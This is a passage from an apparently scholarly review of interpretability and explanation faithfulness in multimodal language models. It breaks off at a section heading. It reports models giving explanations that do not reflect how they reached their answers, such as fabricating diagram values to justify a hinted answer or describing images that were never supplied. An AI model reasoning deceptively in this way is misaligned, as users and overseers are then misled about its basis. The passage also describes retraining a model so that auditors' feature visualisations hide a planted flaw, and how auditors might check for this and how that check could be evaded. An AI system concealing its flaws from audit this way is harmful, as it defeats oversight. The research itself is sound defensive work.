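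For MLLMs, *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) addresses instability caused by where the patch grid falls on an object. Its method combines maps from several views of the same image. When only a small part of the image was masked or revealed, the method had the best deletion and insertion scores on all four models tested. Those scores measure faithfulness under masking, not how much steadier the maps became.

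Steadier patch vectors would make the CLIP maps that X-Shift attacks harder to move, and certified bounds would guarantee a limit on how far they can move. Neither approach would repair the maps, because the score would still not depend on them.

### Manipulated pictures of what a feature detects

Feature visualisation is meant to show what a feature responds to. A feature here is a direction in a network's activations, which an auditor might find with a sparse autoencoder. The method starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts it to activate the feature more strongly. If the result looks like a rifle, the auditor concludes that the feature detects rifles.

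The search that produces a feature visualisation passes through images unlike any photograph. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues exploited this in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024). They retrained the network so that every step among such images led towards a picture of their choice, while also training it to respond to real photographs as before. Their attack leaves the architecture unchanged, whereas earlier ones, such as the attack on a ResNet classifier in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), added components that an inspector could spot. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) also manipulates visualisations by retraining.

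In their CLIP experiment, Bareeva and colleagues built a weapon detector on the ViT-L/14 encoder and trained it to classify assault rifles as non-weapons. An accurate visualisation of the encoder's rifle feature would show a rifle, and an auditor could discover the flaw by seeing that this feature pushed the detector towards "no weapon". After the manipulation, the visualisation looked like a penguin, and its similarity to the chosen penguin photograph rose from 0.60 to 0.88. The detector still misclassified every rifle and recognised 98.0% of other weapons, down from 99.3%. The feature continued to separate rifles from other images perfectly.

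The attacker in this case must control the model, so the most likely attacker is a developer who hands a model to an outside auditor. Bareeva and colleagues suggest that auditors also look at the real photographs that activate a feature most. For the rifle feature, about 91 of the top 100 photographs were the same before and after the manipulation, and none showed a penguin. For a manipulated spider feature in a ResNet-50 classifier, about 72 of the top 100 were the same. The check exposes this attack because the attack was designed to preserve responses to photographs. Bareeva and colleagues also cite work by Nanfack and colleagues, who retrained models to change which photographs activate a feature most, so a developer who expected the check could try to defeat it.

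## Tests of the explanations the model writes itself

Users read the model's chain of thought or a rationale it gives afterwards, and few see a heat map or a feature visualisation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that attribution methods need a lot of computing power on the largest models and mechanistic interpretability needs expertise, while anyone can read an explanation in plain language. Developers also monitor chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour.

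A chain of thought can influence the answer that follows it, because the model computes each new word from all the text before it, whereas a rationale is written after the answer and cannot have influenced it. But the model might give the same answer whatever the chain of thought contained. Asking for reasoning can also change the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, found that three of four small MLLMs answered much less accurately when they wrote a chain of thought first. The reasoning a user gets may therefore accompany an answer that the model would not have given without it.

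### How researchers test a text

Researchers first developed tests of written explanations for text-only models. Parcalabescu and Frank describe three kinds:

- Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut a chain of thought short, insert a mistake or replace part of it with filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the text.
- Turpin and colleagues (2023) add a suggestion to the question, such as "I think the answer is A". If the model switches to A and its explanation doesn't mention the suggestion, the explanation is unfaithful.
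- Atanasova and colleagues (2023) insert a phrase that changes the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions the phrase.

Researchers can also test an explanation by editing the image. If a model's explanation for identifying someone as a doctor is the stethoscope, they can remove the stethoscope from the picture, repeat the question and see whether the answer and the explanation change to match.

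### Editing the evidence that the explanation cites

Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, automated this test, which they call EDCT. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question about a picture. In the same conversation, it explains its answer in five or six sentences, using the most important visual feature.
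2. A separate language model finds the feature that the explanation cites and writes an instruction for changing it, such as replacing the stethoscope with red headphones.
3. An image editor carries out the instruction and tries to leave the rest of the picture alone.
4. The model answers the same question about the edited picture and explains itself again. A language model acting as judge then gives the new answer 1 point if it is consistent with the edit and 0 if not, and scores the new explanation in the same way.

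The score for an edit is the product of the two marks, so the model must pass on both. On 120 questions from OK-VQA, which pairs everyday photographs with questions that require general knowledge, the average score ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the five models failed on about 33 to 57% of the edits.

The 2025 test assumed that changing a decisive feature must change the output in a predictable way. This is unfair when a picture contains redundant evidence. For example, a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen may still correctly answer "car" after the headlights are removed. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) therefore accepts an unchanged answer if the remaining evidence supports it and the new explanation no longer cites the removed feature.

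They also checked the edits automatically. Software outlines the target object, then requires that more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside it have changed. The editor gets one retry, and pictures that fail again do not count. The limit for the background is generous, since an edit could alter a quarter of the surrounding scene and still pass as local.

The 2026 benchmark has 300 image–question pairs, with 160 from OK-VQA, 80 driving scenes from DriveLM and 60 questions about three-dimensional layout from 3DSRBench. The table shows the share of edits after which the answer, the explanation or both were consistent with the edited picture. The last column averages over up to two successive edits per picture.

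| Model | Answer consistent, one edit | Explanation consistent, one edit | Both consistent, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GLM-4.6V-106B | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The failure rates ranged from 40% to 56%. Explanations failed more often than answers, so models sometimes gave an acceptable answer while citing evidence that was no longer in the image.

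### What a failure or a pass means

In one of Ding and colleagues' examples, a model identifies a racket and cites its strings as the reason. After the editor replaces the strings with a solid surface, the model gives the same answer and cites the strings again. Ding and colleagues suggest that it is either misreading the image or relying on what rackets usually look like. The score counts both cases as failures. However, if the model mistakes the solid surface for strings and bases its answer on them, its explanation is wrong about the picture but faithful to the model.

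Some results suggest that errors in perception account for a good part of the failures. Every model scored lowest on the questions about three-dimensional layout, where Gemma3-27B got 0.22 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.43. In a side experiment with 48 driving scenes, Qwen3-VL-8B had to count a vehicle's wheel axles, a task that required no explanation. It counted correctly in 69.0% of the original pictures and 34.5% of the edited ones, although neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of pictures out of 48.

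A pass is weak evidence too, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model answers "tennis racket" because of the wording of the question, then writes its explanation by describing whatever is in the picture. After the edit, it would give the same answer and describe the new picture accurately. The explanation would have nothing to do with how the model chose its answer, but the model would still pass if enough evidence of a racket remained, because the test allows for redundant evidence.

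### How much depends on the judge

Changing the language model that writes the edits and judges the results had a larger effect than changing the image editor. In the 2025 study, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.674 and 0.657 with two editors when Gemini 2.5 Pro filled both roles, but 0.555 and 0.584 when Qwen3-235B did. The best open model scored 0.559, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over it came from a run judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the same family. The open models might also have scored lower with Qwen3-235B, so the drop doesn't prove bias, but it makes the ranking hard to rely on.

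In the 2026 study, the same model scored 0.60 to 0.61 when Qwen3-235B chose and judged the edits, and 0.53 to 0.54 when GPT-5.2 did. That difference is larger than the model's 0.03 lead over GLM-4.6V. Because one language model handled both steps in each run, the comparison cannot show whether GPT-5.2 judged more strictly or chose harder edits. The edits also depend on what each tested model wrote, so two models rarely get the same test, and the test may be easier for a model that cites large, obvious features.

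Human checks support the automatic judge better. Two people reviewed 128 edits and agreed on 88 of the 100 that both could score. The automatic verdict matched theirs in 83 of those 88 cases. The judge is therefore about as reliable as a person at deciding whether a text is consistent with an edited picture. The reviewers had no more access to the model's reasons than the judge did, so their agreement cannot show that consistency is a good measure of faithfulness.

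### Whether the answer and the explanation use the same evidence

In 2024, Parcalabescu and Frank found signs that models use the image more when they explain an answer than when they give one. They tested four MLLMs with 7 billion parameters (BakLLaVA, two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, and mPLUG-Owl3), mostly on 100 random examples per dataset.

Their method gives every word and image patch a Shapley value, which is the average change in an output token's probability when that word or patch joins different selections of the others. For outputs longer than one token, they scale the values for each token so that their sizes add up to 1, then average over the tokens. If φⱼ is the resulting value for input j, the share of the output that comes from text is:

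text share = Σ |φⱼ| over words / Σ |φⱼ| over words and patches

On VQA, a set of free-form questions about photographs, the text share was between 85% and 97% for answers. Across the study's tasks, the text share was 1 to 30 percentage points lower for explanations than for answers, and the drop was larger for chains of thought than for rationales.

An explanation uses the picture more than a one-word answer does because it has to name more of what the picture contains, so the shift doesn't prove that the explanations were unfaithful. But the shift is also what one would expect from models that answer largely from the question and then describe the picture to justify their answers, a behaviour that EDCT can fail to detect.

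Parcalabescu and Frank compared the two sets of contributions directly with a measure called CC-SHAP. It is 1 when the answer and the explanation depend on the inputs in the same way, 0 when the two patterns are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. On multiple-choice tasks, the scores of BakLLaVA and the LLaVA-NeXT models were mostly negative, while mPLUG-Owl3, the newest of the four, scored above zero. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

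CC-SHAP also does not account for the content of the explanation. A model that relied on a patch of sky for both its answer and its explanation would score well even if the explanation mentioned only the bus.

### Planted cues in chest X-ray questions

In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) made controlled changes to the text and images of chest X-ray questions. They scored the chains of thought of six vision-language models on clinical fidelity (whether the reasoning fits the medical evidence), causal attribution (whether it attributes the answer to what influenced it), and confidence calibration (whether its tone is as certain as it should be).

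Four readers rated explanations so that Moll and colleagues could check the automatic scores. The measure of agreement was Kendall's correlation in a version that allows for ties:

| Axis | Correlation between automatic scores and radiologists |
|---|---|
| Causal attribution | 0.670 |
| Clinical fidelity | 0.387 |
| Confidence | 0.091 |

All three figures fall within the range of agreement that Moll and colleagues observed between the radiologists themselves. For confidence, this is weak support, because some radiologists barely agreed with each other either. Moll and colleagues advise caution with the confidence axis, and only the attribution scores have strong support from the radiologists.

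Answer accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning. Some open models matched the proprietary ones on accuracy, but the open models scored 1.4% on attribution and the proprietary ones 25.0%, which is still low. The gap in clinical fidelity was much smaller, with the open models at 31.7% and the proprietary ones at 36.1%. Six models are too few to estimate precisely how strongly accuracy and faithfulness are correlated, but a hospital that chose between these models on accuracy alone would miss a large difference in attribution.

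Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did. Models that mentioned a planted cue did not necessarily base the rest of their reasoning on the X-ray. A test that checks only whether the explanation mentions the cue, as the text-only tests do, would score these explanations too highly.

### Comparing two nearly identical pictures

In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 12 MLLMs two versions of a photograph and asked what had changed, a task meant to prevent guessing. The benchmark has 3,000 pairs, 2,000 with one difference and 1,000 with two to five. Each difference is an object that changes colour, moves or disappears, and people checked the edited pictures.

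For the pairs with one difference, they asked separately whether the pictures were the same and whether they were different. A model contradicts itself if it says yes to both. GPT-4o did so on 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones, and Claude 4.5 Haiku on 16.5% and 37.5%. For several open models, the rate was lower on hard pairs. InternVL2.5-8B's rate fell from 32.5% to 12.5%, but this was not an improvement, because it called 98.4% of the hard pairs the same. A contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but a model can be consistent because it fails to notice any difference.

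For the pairs with several differences, the models first gave the number of differences and then described them. GPT-4o judged what share of the descriptions was correct. GLM-4.5V did best, with 92.5% on the counting measure and 58.3% on the descriptions. Lv and colleagues call this pattern "seeing but lying", but neither measure supports such strong language.

The counting measure gives partial credit for close answers, so an answer of 3 scores 75% when the true number is 4. A model that always answered 3, regardless of the input, would score between 69% and 77% on this benchmark, higher than 8 of the 12 models scored. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model perceived the changes. The measure for descriptions is called "reasoning faithfulness", but it tests whether the descriptions are true. A model that perceived a red chair as orange and described it as orange would lose the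 point, even though its description matched what it perceived. The description scores also largely track perception. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between this measure and how well they identified the types of object that had changed is about 0.87.

In a separate experiment, Lv and colleagues covered random blocks of the image and measured the accuracy of five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and LLaVA-1.5-7B, on four general benchmarks (MMBench, MMStar, MathVista and MathVision). They report that accuracy dropped only marginally with up to 75% of the image hidden, and show this in a graph without giving the underlying figures.

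Lv and colleagues conclude that the models often relied on the text instead of specific visual details. Language priors are a likely reason, but random blocks can also leave enough of the picture visible to answer the question. For example, a quarter of a photograph of a bus may well show the bus's color. The experiment did not measure how covering parts of the image affected the explanations, although any explanation that cited a covered detail would have been easy to detect.

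Hints in the text had a much larger effect. On MathVision, one type of hint raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 33.5% to 83.2%. Lv and colleagues describe that hint as formatting that adds no information, but such a large rise suggests that the hint gave away the answer, as the hints in their worked examples do. In those examples, the model made up values for the diagram and did faulty arithmetic to reach the answer in the hint. A user who saw only the chain of thought would think the model had calculated the answer from the picture.

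### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions that refer to a picture and sent them without one. One question, for example, asks what type of fracture is visible in an X-ray. The questions cover 20 categories, from radiology to number plates. They call an answer a mirage if it describes the missing picture without expressing any doubt.

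The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Most models produced them 90 to 100% of the time after Asadi and colleagues added a standard instruction to base statements on the visual evidence. The models' descriptions were detailed and often contradicted each other. For the same missing microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle.

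These rates may be somewhat too high. GPT-5 judged the responses, with instructions to check only whether each one mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every other response counted as a mirage, even if it was too short or too general to describe a picture. The tests also used the interfaces for software developers. Asadi and colleagues noticed that the models acknowledged the missing image more often in the ordinary chat interfaces, although adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" brought the mirages back at similar rates.

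Mirages could cause harm in medicine. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five types of medical image, using a prompt that said an image was attached when none was. The model diagnosed disease more often than it reported normal findings, and its diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload failed unnoticed, a patient could receive an alarming diagnosis supported by invented visual evidence.

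Across six benchmarks, four models also kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. This ratio is not corrected for guessing. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would still keep 67% of its accuracy.

Asadi and colleagues also claim that, in every case, a model's score without images was larger than the gain from adding them. Their own counts for Gemini-3-Pro contradict this on two benchmarks, unless they assigned those counts to the wrong models. On the microscopy benchmark MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro answered 32.1% of the questions correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points.

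Reading a model's explanation, however carefully, cannot establish that the model used the image. Asadi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that takes only text on 100,000 question–answer pairs from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it outperformed the leading MLLMs and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in the benchmark's questions, so its score is little evidence of medical skill. It also wrote visual reasoning that in some cases was indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

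GPT-5.1 scored lower on most types of question when told that the image was missing and that it should guess. Asadi and colleagues infer that models work differently when they behave as if an image were present. There may be a simpler explanation, since changing a prompt can affect accuracy in many ways. Asadi and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) studies mirages in two open models. With the image present, simple classifiers could predict from the models' activations which questions tended to produce mirages. The study suggests that there are two kinds. In the first, the model behaves as though it had an internal picture of content that isn't there, and in the second, it answers from patterns in the text without using visual representations. Cleaning up a benchmark's wording might prevent the second kind but probably not the first.

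### The objection to perturbation tests

Nearly all of this evidence comes from changing an input and comparing outputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that such tests are unsuitable for language models' self-explanations. Their position paper covers text-only models and reports no new experiments, but its objections also apply to MLLMs.

A model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, so a single change after an edit may have nothing to do with the edit. Repeating the test deals with this problem for averages. Ding and colleagues ran their whole benchmark five times on Gemini 2.5 Flash and got a mean score of 0.578 with a standard deviation of 0.036. Random variation of that size cannot explain a failure rate of about 40%, though it could easily reverse the order of models a few points apart. The result is less reassuring about single cases. To judge one explanation,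 an auditor would have to repeat both the original and the edited question and count how often the output changes with the same picture.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that removing a comma can change an answer, so two inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model. This matters most when a test treats a change in the output as a failure. In the racket example, the model failed by continuing to cite the strings after they were gone, which oversensitivity would make less likely. When an edit does change the answer, researchers need a control edit of similar size to something irrelevant, as Lotfinia and colleagues used with their black rectangles. EDCT has no such control, so a changed answer may reflect a general disturbance instead of the feature the explanation cited.

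A model may also ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider this a weakness of perturbation tests, but concede that it can be evidence of unfaithfulness. If a model cites certain words or objects to explain its answer, but gives the same answer when they are removed, the explanation may be wrong about what the answer was based on. This inference is safe only when nothing else in the input supports the same answer, so the 2026 version of EDCT also examines the new explanation.

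A harder objection to answer is that artificial inputs can contain traces that a model reacts to. Ding and colleagues obtained similar scores with two image editors, so the quirks of one editor are unlikely to have produced the failures, although both editors could leave similar traces. Xiong and colleagues guarded against this better in their X-ray benchmark by also redrawing the background and dropping every case in which that changed the answer.

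In 2024, Parcalabescu and Frank reported a related problem: when they ran several of the older tests on questions with free-form answers, the tests rated either 0% or 100% of the explanations as consistent. This was partly because it was hard to decide whether two differently worded answers meant the same thing. For example, a model first placed a horse "on the sidewalk" and later at a "city intersection". The human checks of EDCT suggest that newer language models can handle most such comparisons. The older tests gave more informative results on multiple-choice questions, where answers are easy to compare.

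CC-SHAP avoids that difficulty but is still open to the wider objection. Parcalabescu and Frank call it "edit-free", but computing Shapley values requires running the model on many inputs with missing words and image patches, and these inputs are less natural than a well-edited photograph.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers also judge self-explanations by whether they help people make good decisions. This would supplement tests of faithfulness, since they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They suggest treating the explanation as an argument for a person to examine. A doctor can check an argument for a diagnosis against the X-ray, but this does not help an investigator who wants to know why the model missed a tumour, because the X-ray contains no record of how the model reached its answer.

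## Experiments that read and change internal states

A model's activations are the closest thing to a record of how it reached an answer, because all its processing of an image passes through them. Reading activations takes less work than changing them but is more likely to mislead. Changing them gives causal evidence, but the result depends on what the researcher replaces them with.

### Attention that collects on irrelevant patches

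Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, each with its own attention weights. Within a head, the weights from a word to itself and all earlier tokens add up to 1. Each token also has a value vector, which the head multiplies by the token's weight to get its contribution to the word. An attention map shows the weights but not the values. Suppose a patch of wall has a weight of 0.60 and a value of length 0.05, while a patch of the bus has a weight of 0.05 and a value of length 2. The wall is 12 times as bright as the bus on the map, but its contribution has a length of 0.03, while the bus's has a length of 0.10.

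In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a few image patches in LLaVA-1.5-7B, mostly in the background, regularly attracted a lot of attention whether the word was "knife" or "cup". They called these patches visual attention sinks. Two particular entries in the patches' vectors were extremely large. The same two entries are large for the marker at the start of the text, which language models also attend to heavily whatever the input. Performance hardly changed when the researchers stopped the words from attending to the sinks, but it fell significantly when they blocked the same number of random visual tokens.

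They then moved some of the attention from the sinks to other patches, but only in heads that already focused on the image. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, from 62.0% to 63.5%. When they did the same in every head, the model stopped producing usable answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks they tried. Many heads apparently depend on sinks to absorb surplus attention, even though the sinks' content may be irrelevant.

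Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, looked for attention sinks in ten newer models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families. They counted an image patch as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if the image's attention were spread evenly across patches. In seven of the models, sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of the attention on the image at the layer where they were strongest.

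A token's attention weight depends on how well its key vector matches the query vector of the word attending to it. Zhang and colleagues found that a patch becomes a sink when its key points in the same direction as the key of the text token that serves as the main sink. They tested this on 20 images and four models. When they removed that direction from the sinks' keys, the sinks' share of the image's attention fell to zero. When they gave eight random patches the text sink's key, those patches drew 91 to 97% of the image's attention, compared with at most 9% for a random key of the same length.

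They then used a similar edit to clean the attention maps across whole models. The table shows how often the most-attended patch lay on the object in question and how the edit affected the answers.

| Model | Top patch on the object, before | After | Accuracy, before | After | Same answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 47% | 73% | 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% | 41% | 73% | 73% | 98% |
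| InternVL3.5-8B | 0% | 72% | 71% | 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 0% | 16% | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1% | 0% | 68% | 65% | 85% |

For the first four models, the maps differ greatly while behaviour barely changes, so the brightest point on the raw map does not indicate what the model used. Zhang and colleagues interpret the cleaned map as a record of where the model looks, which goes further than their evidence. Showing the model a close-up of the region the cleaned map ranked highest raised accuracy in 39 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, by 4.3 points on average. The close-up evidently helped, but the model's first answer may not have depended on that region.

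Gemma-4 is an exception, and ignoring its sinks is risky. Most of its layers can attend only to nearby tokens, and the text sink is too far from the question, so a few image patches act as sinks instead. These patches have value vectors of ordinary size and supply most of what attention passes on in those layers. A bright background spot in an attention map may therefore be irrelevant in Qwen3-VL but matter in Gemma-4.

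Other studies disagree about where sinks come from and whether they matter. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) reports that sinks from the image encoder play a crucial role once they reach the language model. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) finds that the language model largely ignores the encoder's sinks and forms its own. The two studies disagree partly because they use "sink" for different tokens. Zhang and colleagues provide useful evidence on the origin of the language model's sinks by comparing InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, which share an image encoder but have different language models. Sinks took 2% of the image's attention in the first model and 24% in the second.

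### Information that a probe finds and the model ignores

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the probe predicts, for example, that the bus is red.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is +1 for a red bus and −1 for a blue one, but the next step of the model uses only the second. The probe will identify the colour correctly every time, although the number it reads cannot influence the answer. Real models have many directions in their activations that later steps ignore. After attention, each layer passes every token's vector through a block called an MLP, which expands the vector and then compresses it. If the MLP compresses 4,000 numbers to 1,000, at least 3,000 dimensions of the expanded vector have no effect on its output.

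The blur detector in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* may be a practical example, since it picked up blur that rarely changed the answers. Probes can also learn the wrong thing. Reviewing earlier work in *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) note that results depend on the probe's design and on accidental correlations in the data. For instance, if most of the dog pictures in a training set show grass, a probe for dogs may partly detect grass. Researchers can test for this by editing out the dog and leaving the grass. To find out whether the model uses the information a probe detects, they have to change the activation.

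### Decoding visual tokens into words

The logit lens needs no training. It takes a vector h from a middle layer and applies the model's own final step, using a matrix W that has one row for each vocabulary entry:

word probabilities = softmax(W h)

The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. For a visual token, the result is a list of words that may describe the patch.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, tried this on LLaVA-1.5 and were surprised that it worked. Recognisable words appeared for visual tokens in the middle to late layers. They extended the analysis to Qwen2-VL-2B. Some background tokens produced words about the whole picture, such as the number of objects, but Neo and colleagues warn that this may be an artefact of how the language model processes those tokens.

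A token may still contain plenty of information when the lens output makes no sense. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that the lens decoded image patches as commas, "a" and "in", even in late layers. After the study removed a component common to text representations, the lens decoded the patches as "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, argue that the logit lens compares visual tokens with the wrong thing. Its rows suit vectors that are about to become the next word, whereas a visual token has no next word to predict. Their alternative has three steps:

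1. Run about three million image captions through the language model and store the vectors it computes for the words at several layers.
2. Take a visual token and find the five stored vectors most similar to it.
3. Return the words those vectors came from, with their captions.

One example image patch contained the written word "couch". LatentLens returned "couch", while the logit lens returned "potato", presumably because it was continuing the phrase "couch potato".

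Across 15 vision-language models, GPT-5 judged 68% of visual tokens interpretable with LatentLens and 24% with the logit lens. The logit lens did worst in early layers, where fewer than 25% of tokens were judged interpretable in each of the nine models that Krojer and colleagues assembled themselves. Among existing models, LatentLens averaged 55 to 62% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, but 33 to 35% for the larger LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

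The gap between 68% and 24% probably overstates the difference between the methods. GPT-5 counted a token as interpretable if any of its five words fitted the patch, was conceptually related to it, or described something elsewhere in the picture. Nearly every word in a caption collection refers to something a photograph might show, while the logit lens also draws on word fragments and punctuation, so a poor match from the captions is more likely to pass than one from the logit lens. Restricting the logit lens to words in the captions would show how much this matters. Human ratings agreed substantially with GPT-5's (Cohen's kappa was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement), but people applying the same lenient rule would also favour caption words.

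Krojer and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test whether their descriptions predict anything about the model's behaviour, so a token described as "clock tower" might have no effect on the answer.

### Activation patching in three runs

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes activation patching as three runs of a text-only model. The method works the same way with images. Suppose the question is "Is the bus red?" The researcher measures how strongly the model favors "yes" with M, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The numbers in this example are invented.

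1. In the clean run, the model sees a red bus, and M is 4. The software saves all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model sees the same picture with a blue bus, and M is −2.
3. In the patched run, the model sees the blue bus again, but the software replaces one activation, such as the output of attention layer 12, with the saved one from the clean run. M rises to 2.5.

The normalised effect is the share of the difference that the patch restores:

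effect = (M patched − M corrupted) / (M clean − M corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it completely restored the clean result. A high value can be trivial. For example, replacing the vectors of all the visual tokens before the first layer always gives 1, because it is equivalent to restoring the red bus to the image.

The patch can also go the other way, from the blue-bus run into the red-bus run. Suppose M then falls only from 4 to 3, which is 0.17 of the difference between the two runs. Layer 12 can restore most of the preference for "yes", but the model hardly depends on it, perhaps because another layer also carries the colour. Reporting only one direction could therefore make the layer look crucial or marginal, depending on which direction was reported.

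### How to corrupt a picture

Changing one fact is harder in an image than in text, where a researcher can replace "red" with "blue" and still have an ordinary sentence. Early studies therefore often disturbed the whole image. According to Wang and colleagues, Palit and colleagues (2023) added Gaussian noise to the whole image when studying BLIP, an early vision-language model, and found that deeper layers mattered most. Basu and colleagues (2024) found factual knowledge in early layers. The two studies differed in more than one way, so the corruption method may not explain the disagreement.

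Noise removes the bus, the road and any sign that the input is a photograph, as well as the colour of the bus. It can also make a model more likely to answer "no", as it did in the chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues. Suppose noise lowers M to −5 in the bus example. Patching a component that only detects "this is a normal photograph" might raise M to −1 by undoing this tendency to answer "no". The component's effect would be 4/9, or 0.44, although it contains nothing about colour. If the corrupted picture were the blue bus instead, the component would have the same activation in both runs, and its effect would be 0.

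Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025) avoided noise by retrieving similar pictures or generating altered ones from text instructions. Wang and colleagues object that these pictures can also differ in the background or the main object. Their own method, V-SEAM, uses GPT-4o to rewrite the question (for example, changing "red" to "green"), segmentation software to outline the relevant object, and an image editor to change only that region. They inspected the results and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or spread beyond the region. They also kept only questions that the model answered correctly before the edit and incorrectly after it.

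### Attention heads in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP

Wang and colleagues applied V-SEAM to LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, using 12,647 yes-or-no questions from GQA about attributes, objects and relations. The models generally connected words with objects in layers 5 to 10, and with attributes and relations in layers 9 to 15. In LLaVA-1.5, the most influential attention layer for the answer was layer 16, and the most influential MLP was in layer 18. In InstructBLIP, they were layers 13 and 23. The researchers report the rise in the correct answer's score without dividing it by the clean–corrupted difference, so questions with a large difference can dominate the averages.

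For individual heads, they instead replaced one head's output at a time with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured the change in the correct answer's probability. Positive heads are those whose replacement lowered this probability most on questions the model had answered correctly, and negative heads are those whose replacement raised it most on questions the model had got wrong. This step used the original pictures, so the careful image edits support the findings about layers but not those about heads.

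In LLaVA-1.5, the positive heads included head 1 in layer 16 for attributes and head 8 in layer 13 for relations. Head 11 in each of layers 29, 30 and 31 was negative for all three types of question. Head 11 in layer 0 was positive for objects and negative for relations, so a head's label can depend on the type of question. The table gives the percentage accuracy after different changes to the heads. Rescaling strengthens the positive heads and weakens the negative ones.

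| Model | Change | Attributes | Objects | Relations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 77.5 | 93.4 | 83.3 | 84.7 |
| | Ten positive heads removed | 75.0 | 92.3 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| | Ten negative heads removed | 81.8 | 94.9 | 88.9 | 88.5 |
| | Ten random heads removed | 77.5 | 93.2 | 83.0 | 84.6 |
| | Rescaling | 82.8 | 95.0 | 90.7 | 89.5 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | None | 79.5 | 93.1 | 88.6 | 87.0 |
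| | Ten positive heads removed | 77.9 | 91.1 | 77.8 | 82.3 |
| | Ten negative heads removed | 82.8 | 95.2 | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| | Ten random heads removed | 79.3 | 93.0 | 89.5 | 87.3 |
| | Rescaling | 84.1 | 95.7 | 95.2 | 91.7 |

The selected heads clearly matter more than random ones. But removing LLaVA-1.5's ten most helpful heads lowered its score by only 2.4 points on average, so the model must be able to reach most of its answers without them.

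The improvements from rescaling come partly from selection, because Wang and colleagues chose the heads and measured accuracy on the same questions. When they chose LLaVA-1.5's heads using a random 10% of the questions, average accuracy rose by 2.7 points, about half the gain from using all the questions. On POPE, a separate test of whether objects are present, rescaling the heads chosen on GQA raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points.

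The POPE results also suggest that the edited model became more likely to answer "yes". On one subset, it correctly confirmed 79.8% of the objects present, up from 76.7%. If "yes" was the right answer to half the questions, the published scores imply that it also wrongly reported 6.6% of the absent objects, up from 5.1%. A second subset shows the same pattern, but the third does not. Some of the "negative" heads may therefore push the model towards "no" in general, which would also explain why the same heads are negative for attributes, objects and relations.

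### When a patch opens an unused route

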